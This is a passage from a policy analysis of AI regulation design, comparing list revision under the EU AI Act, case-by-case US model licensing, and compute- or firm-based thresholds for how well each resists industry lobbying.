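### Whether frequent revision helps

Officials who can add entries to the list can usually remove them too. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work over 12 years. At each review, officials have a 5% chance of adding a use and a 10% chance of removing one. In the last row, a stricter legal test cuts the chance of removal to 2%.

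| Rule for revising the list | Chance of at least one addition | Chance of at least one removal |
|---|---|---|
| Review every four years | 14% | 27% |
| Review every year | 46% | 72% |
| Review every year, with a stricter test for removal | 46% | 22% |

Yearly reviews help the list keep up with new uses, but they make it more likely to lose old ones. The stricter test still lets the list keep up and prevents most of those losses. The example treats every review alike, which probably makes frequent reviews look better than they are. A trade association can take part every year, while a small charity may manage only one review in four.

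The AI Act has a stricter test of this kind. To remove a use from Annex III, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection in EU law. A banking association could not get credit scoring removed just by showing that the duties were expensive.

The Commission may be able to avoid the stricter test for removing an entry, because Article 7 also lets it modify entries under the same conditions as for adding them. If it limited the hiring entry to employers with more than 250 staff, the systems still covered would be in a listed area and as risky as before. The change would therefore seem to meet both conditions, even though it exempted smaller employers' hiring tools. Opponents could argue that it was in effect a removal and had to pass the stricter test. No court has ruled on this.

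The stricter test also binds only the Commission. The Parliament and the Council did not have to meet it when they moved machinery to Section B, because they did so by passing a new law. An industry that could not meet the test for removal has good reason to wait for the next general reform and ask lawmakers for the change instead.

The same reform gave the Commission the power to lighten, but not increase, the duties on Section A products. The European Parliament and Council added the condition that this must not lower the overall level of protection. Still, the Commission has a deadline of August 2027 for lightening duties and none for adding a use to Annex III, so its staff will probably work on the lighter duties first.

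Making removal difficult has drawbacks too. Companies will fight harder against a new entry if they expect it to be permanent, and officials may hesitate to add one that they could not easily correct. If a compute threshold could only be lowered, it would also cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grew. Lawmakers could instead allow the threshold to rise only if the regulator had tested some of the models that would become exempt and found no serious danger, a condition that Article 51(3) does not include.

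### Deciding case by case

US officials have used a more flexible method, dealing with one model at a time. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and discusses one analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

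This approach lets officials deal with a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train and fits no entry on a list. They can also act, and change their minds, much faster than a legislature can. For example, Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days.

But outsiders can check very little of it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether a rival's equally capable model would get the same treatment. If a company persuaded officials not to act, the public might see no sign that they had considered acting. We therefore cannot estimate how often lobbying succeeds under this design. Officials can also reverse a strict decision as quickly as they made it.

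Case-by-case decisions do not have to be this secret. The European Commission, for example, has to use published criteria and a public list when it designates a model below 10^25. Some secrecy is reasonable, since explaining how a model helps attackers could help them. Officials could still publish the date of each decision, the criterion behind it and the conditions for lifting it.

### Designs that combine several methods

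Lawmakers can also combine parts of these designs. The table gives a rough judgement of how four combinations would perform on the measures used for lists and thresholds, and of where companies would be most likely to apply pressure.

| Design | How often narrowing would succeed | What one success would exempt | Visibility | Ease of reversal | Likeliest point of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
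| Compute screen followed by capability tests | Fairly often | Many models, if passing ends all strict duties | Low | Fairly easy if an agency sets the tests | The pass mark and the testing budget |
| General clause with a list of examples | Often | Usually one type of product | Low | Easy if officials narrowed it through guidance | Official guidance on the clause |
| Number that adjusts by formula | Rarely after the law passes | Many models, and more each year | High at first, then low | Hard, because it takes a new law | The rate of change in the formula |
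| Rules for firms | Fairly often | Everything a company develops | Fairly high | Hard if the definition is in a statute | The definition of a covered firm |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute alone. They think it may work best, if lawmakers use it at all, as an easy first filter for finding developers that need closer attention. One reason to keep it is that test results come too late to trigger a duty to choose training data carefully. A law could attach early duties to compute and later ones to test results.

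The tests would need many staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, who can do 432 person-months of work a year. If each model kept three people busy for two months, 30 models would take 180 person-months. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 235 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Testing that many would take 1,410 person-months, more than three times what the unit could do in a year.

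A company could therefore weaken this design by opposing the regulator's budget, without changing the threshold or the test. It would have a reason to do so if models waiting for a test stay outside the strict tier, because it would gain from delays. If those models stay in the strict tier, developers have a reason to support a larger budget, because more staff could clear their models sooner. Under the 2026 reform, the Commission should give its AI Office adequate staff, but the amount is left to the normal budget process.

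A general clause might cover any AI system that strongly influences decisions about a person's livelihood, home, health or legal rights, with hiring and credit scoring as examples. Debt collection and tenant screening would probably be covered from the start, as a new drug is under Britain's effect-based law. Companies would then lobby, one product at a time, over guidance on what "strongly influences" means. They might also decide for themselves that the clause did not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier AI policy in New York suggesting that such a rule may have little effect when companies make that decision alone.

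If a threshold adjusts by formula, nobody has to decide on a new number each year. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, and requires the Commission to adjust the figure if the population changes by 5% or more. This works because there is little dispute about the size of the EU's population. A compute formula would have to assume a rate of progress, which is much harder to measure.

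Suppose a law starts at 10^26 FLOP and lowers the threshold each year to match gains in efficiency. If the law assumes sixfold gains a year, the threshold after three years is about 4.6 × 10^23. If lobbyists persuade lawmakers to assume twofold gains, it is 1.25 × 10^25, or 27 times as high. Few readers of the bill would notice how much this assumption matters. Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, but then it would depend on figures that a handful of developers control.

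Rules for firms would cover a company's work as a whole. Suppose a developer trains eight separate models in a year, each with 5 × 10^25 operations. None reaches 10^26, so SB 53 would not apply based on those models alone, although the company has used 4 × 10^26 operations in total. A rule based on a company's total training compute would cover it. Brundage and colleagues make a related case for auditing whole companies, arguing that risk also depends on hardware, security and how managers make decisions, and that a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally.

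Bommasani and colleagues warn against using ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. A small company like DeepSeek can build a very influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Total spending on AI development, or total training compute, would be a better measure.

Companies would then have reason to argue about which affiliates, joint ventures and rented data centres count towards the total. An exemption that fitted only one of a dozen well-known developers would be easy to spot, but raising the threshold for all of them would attract less suspicion, especially if supporters presented the change as help for start-ups, as California's lawmakers did when they first added a revenue condition to SB 53.
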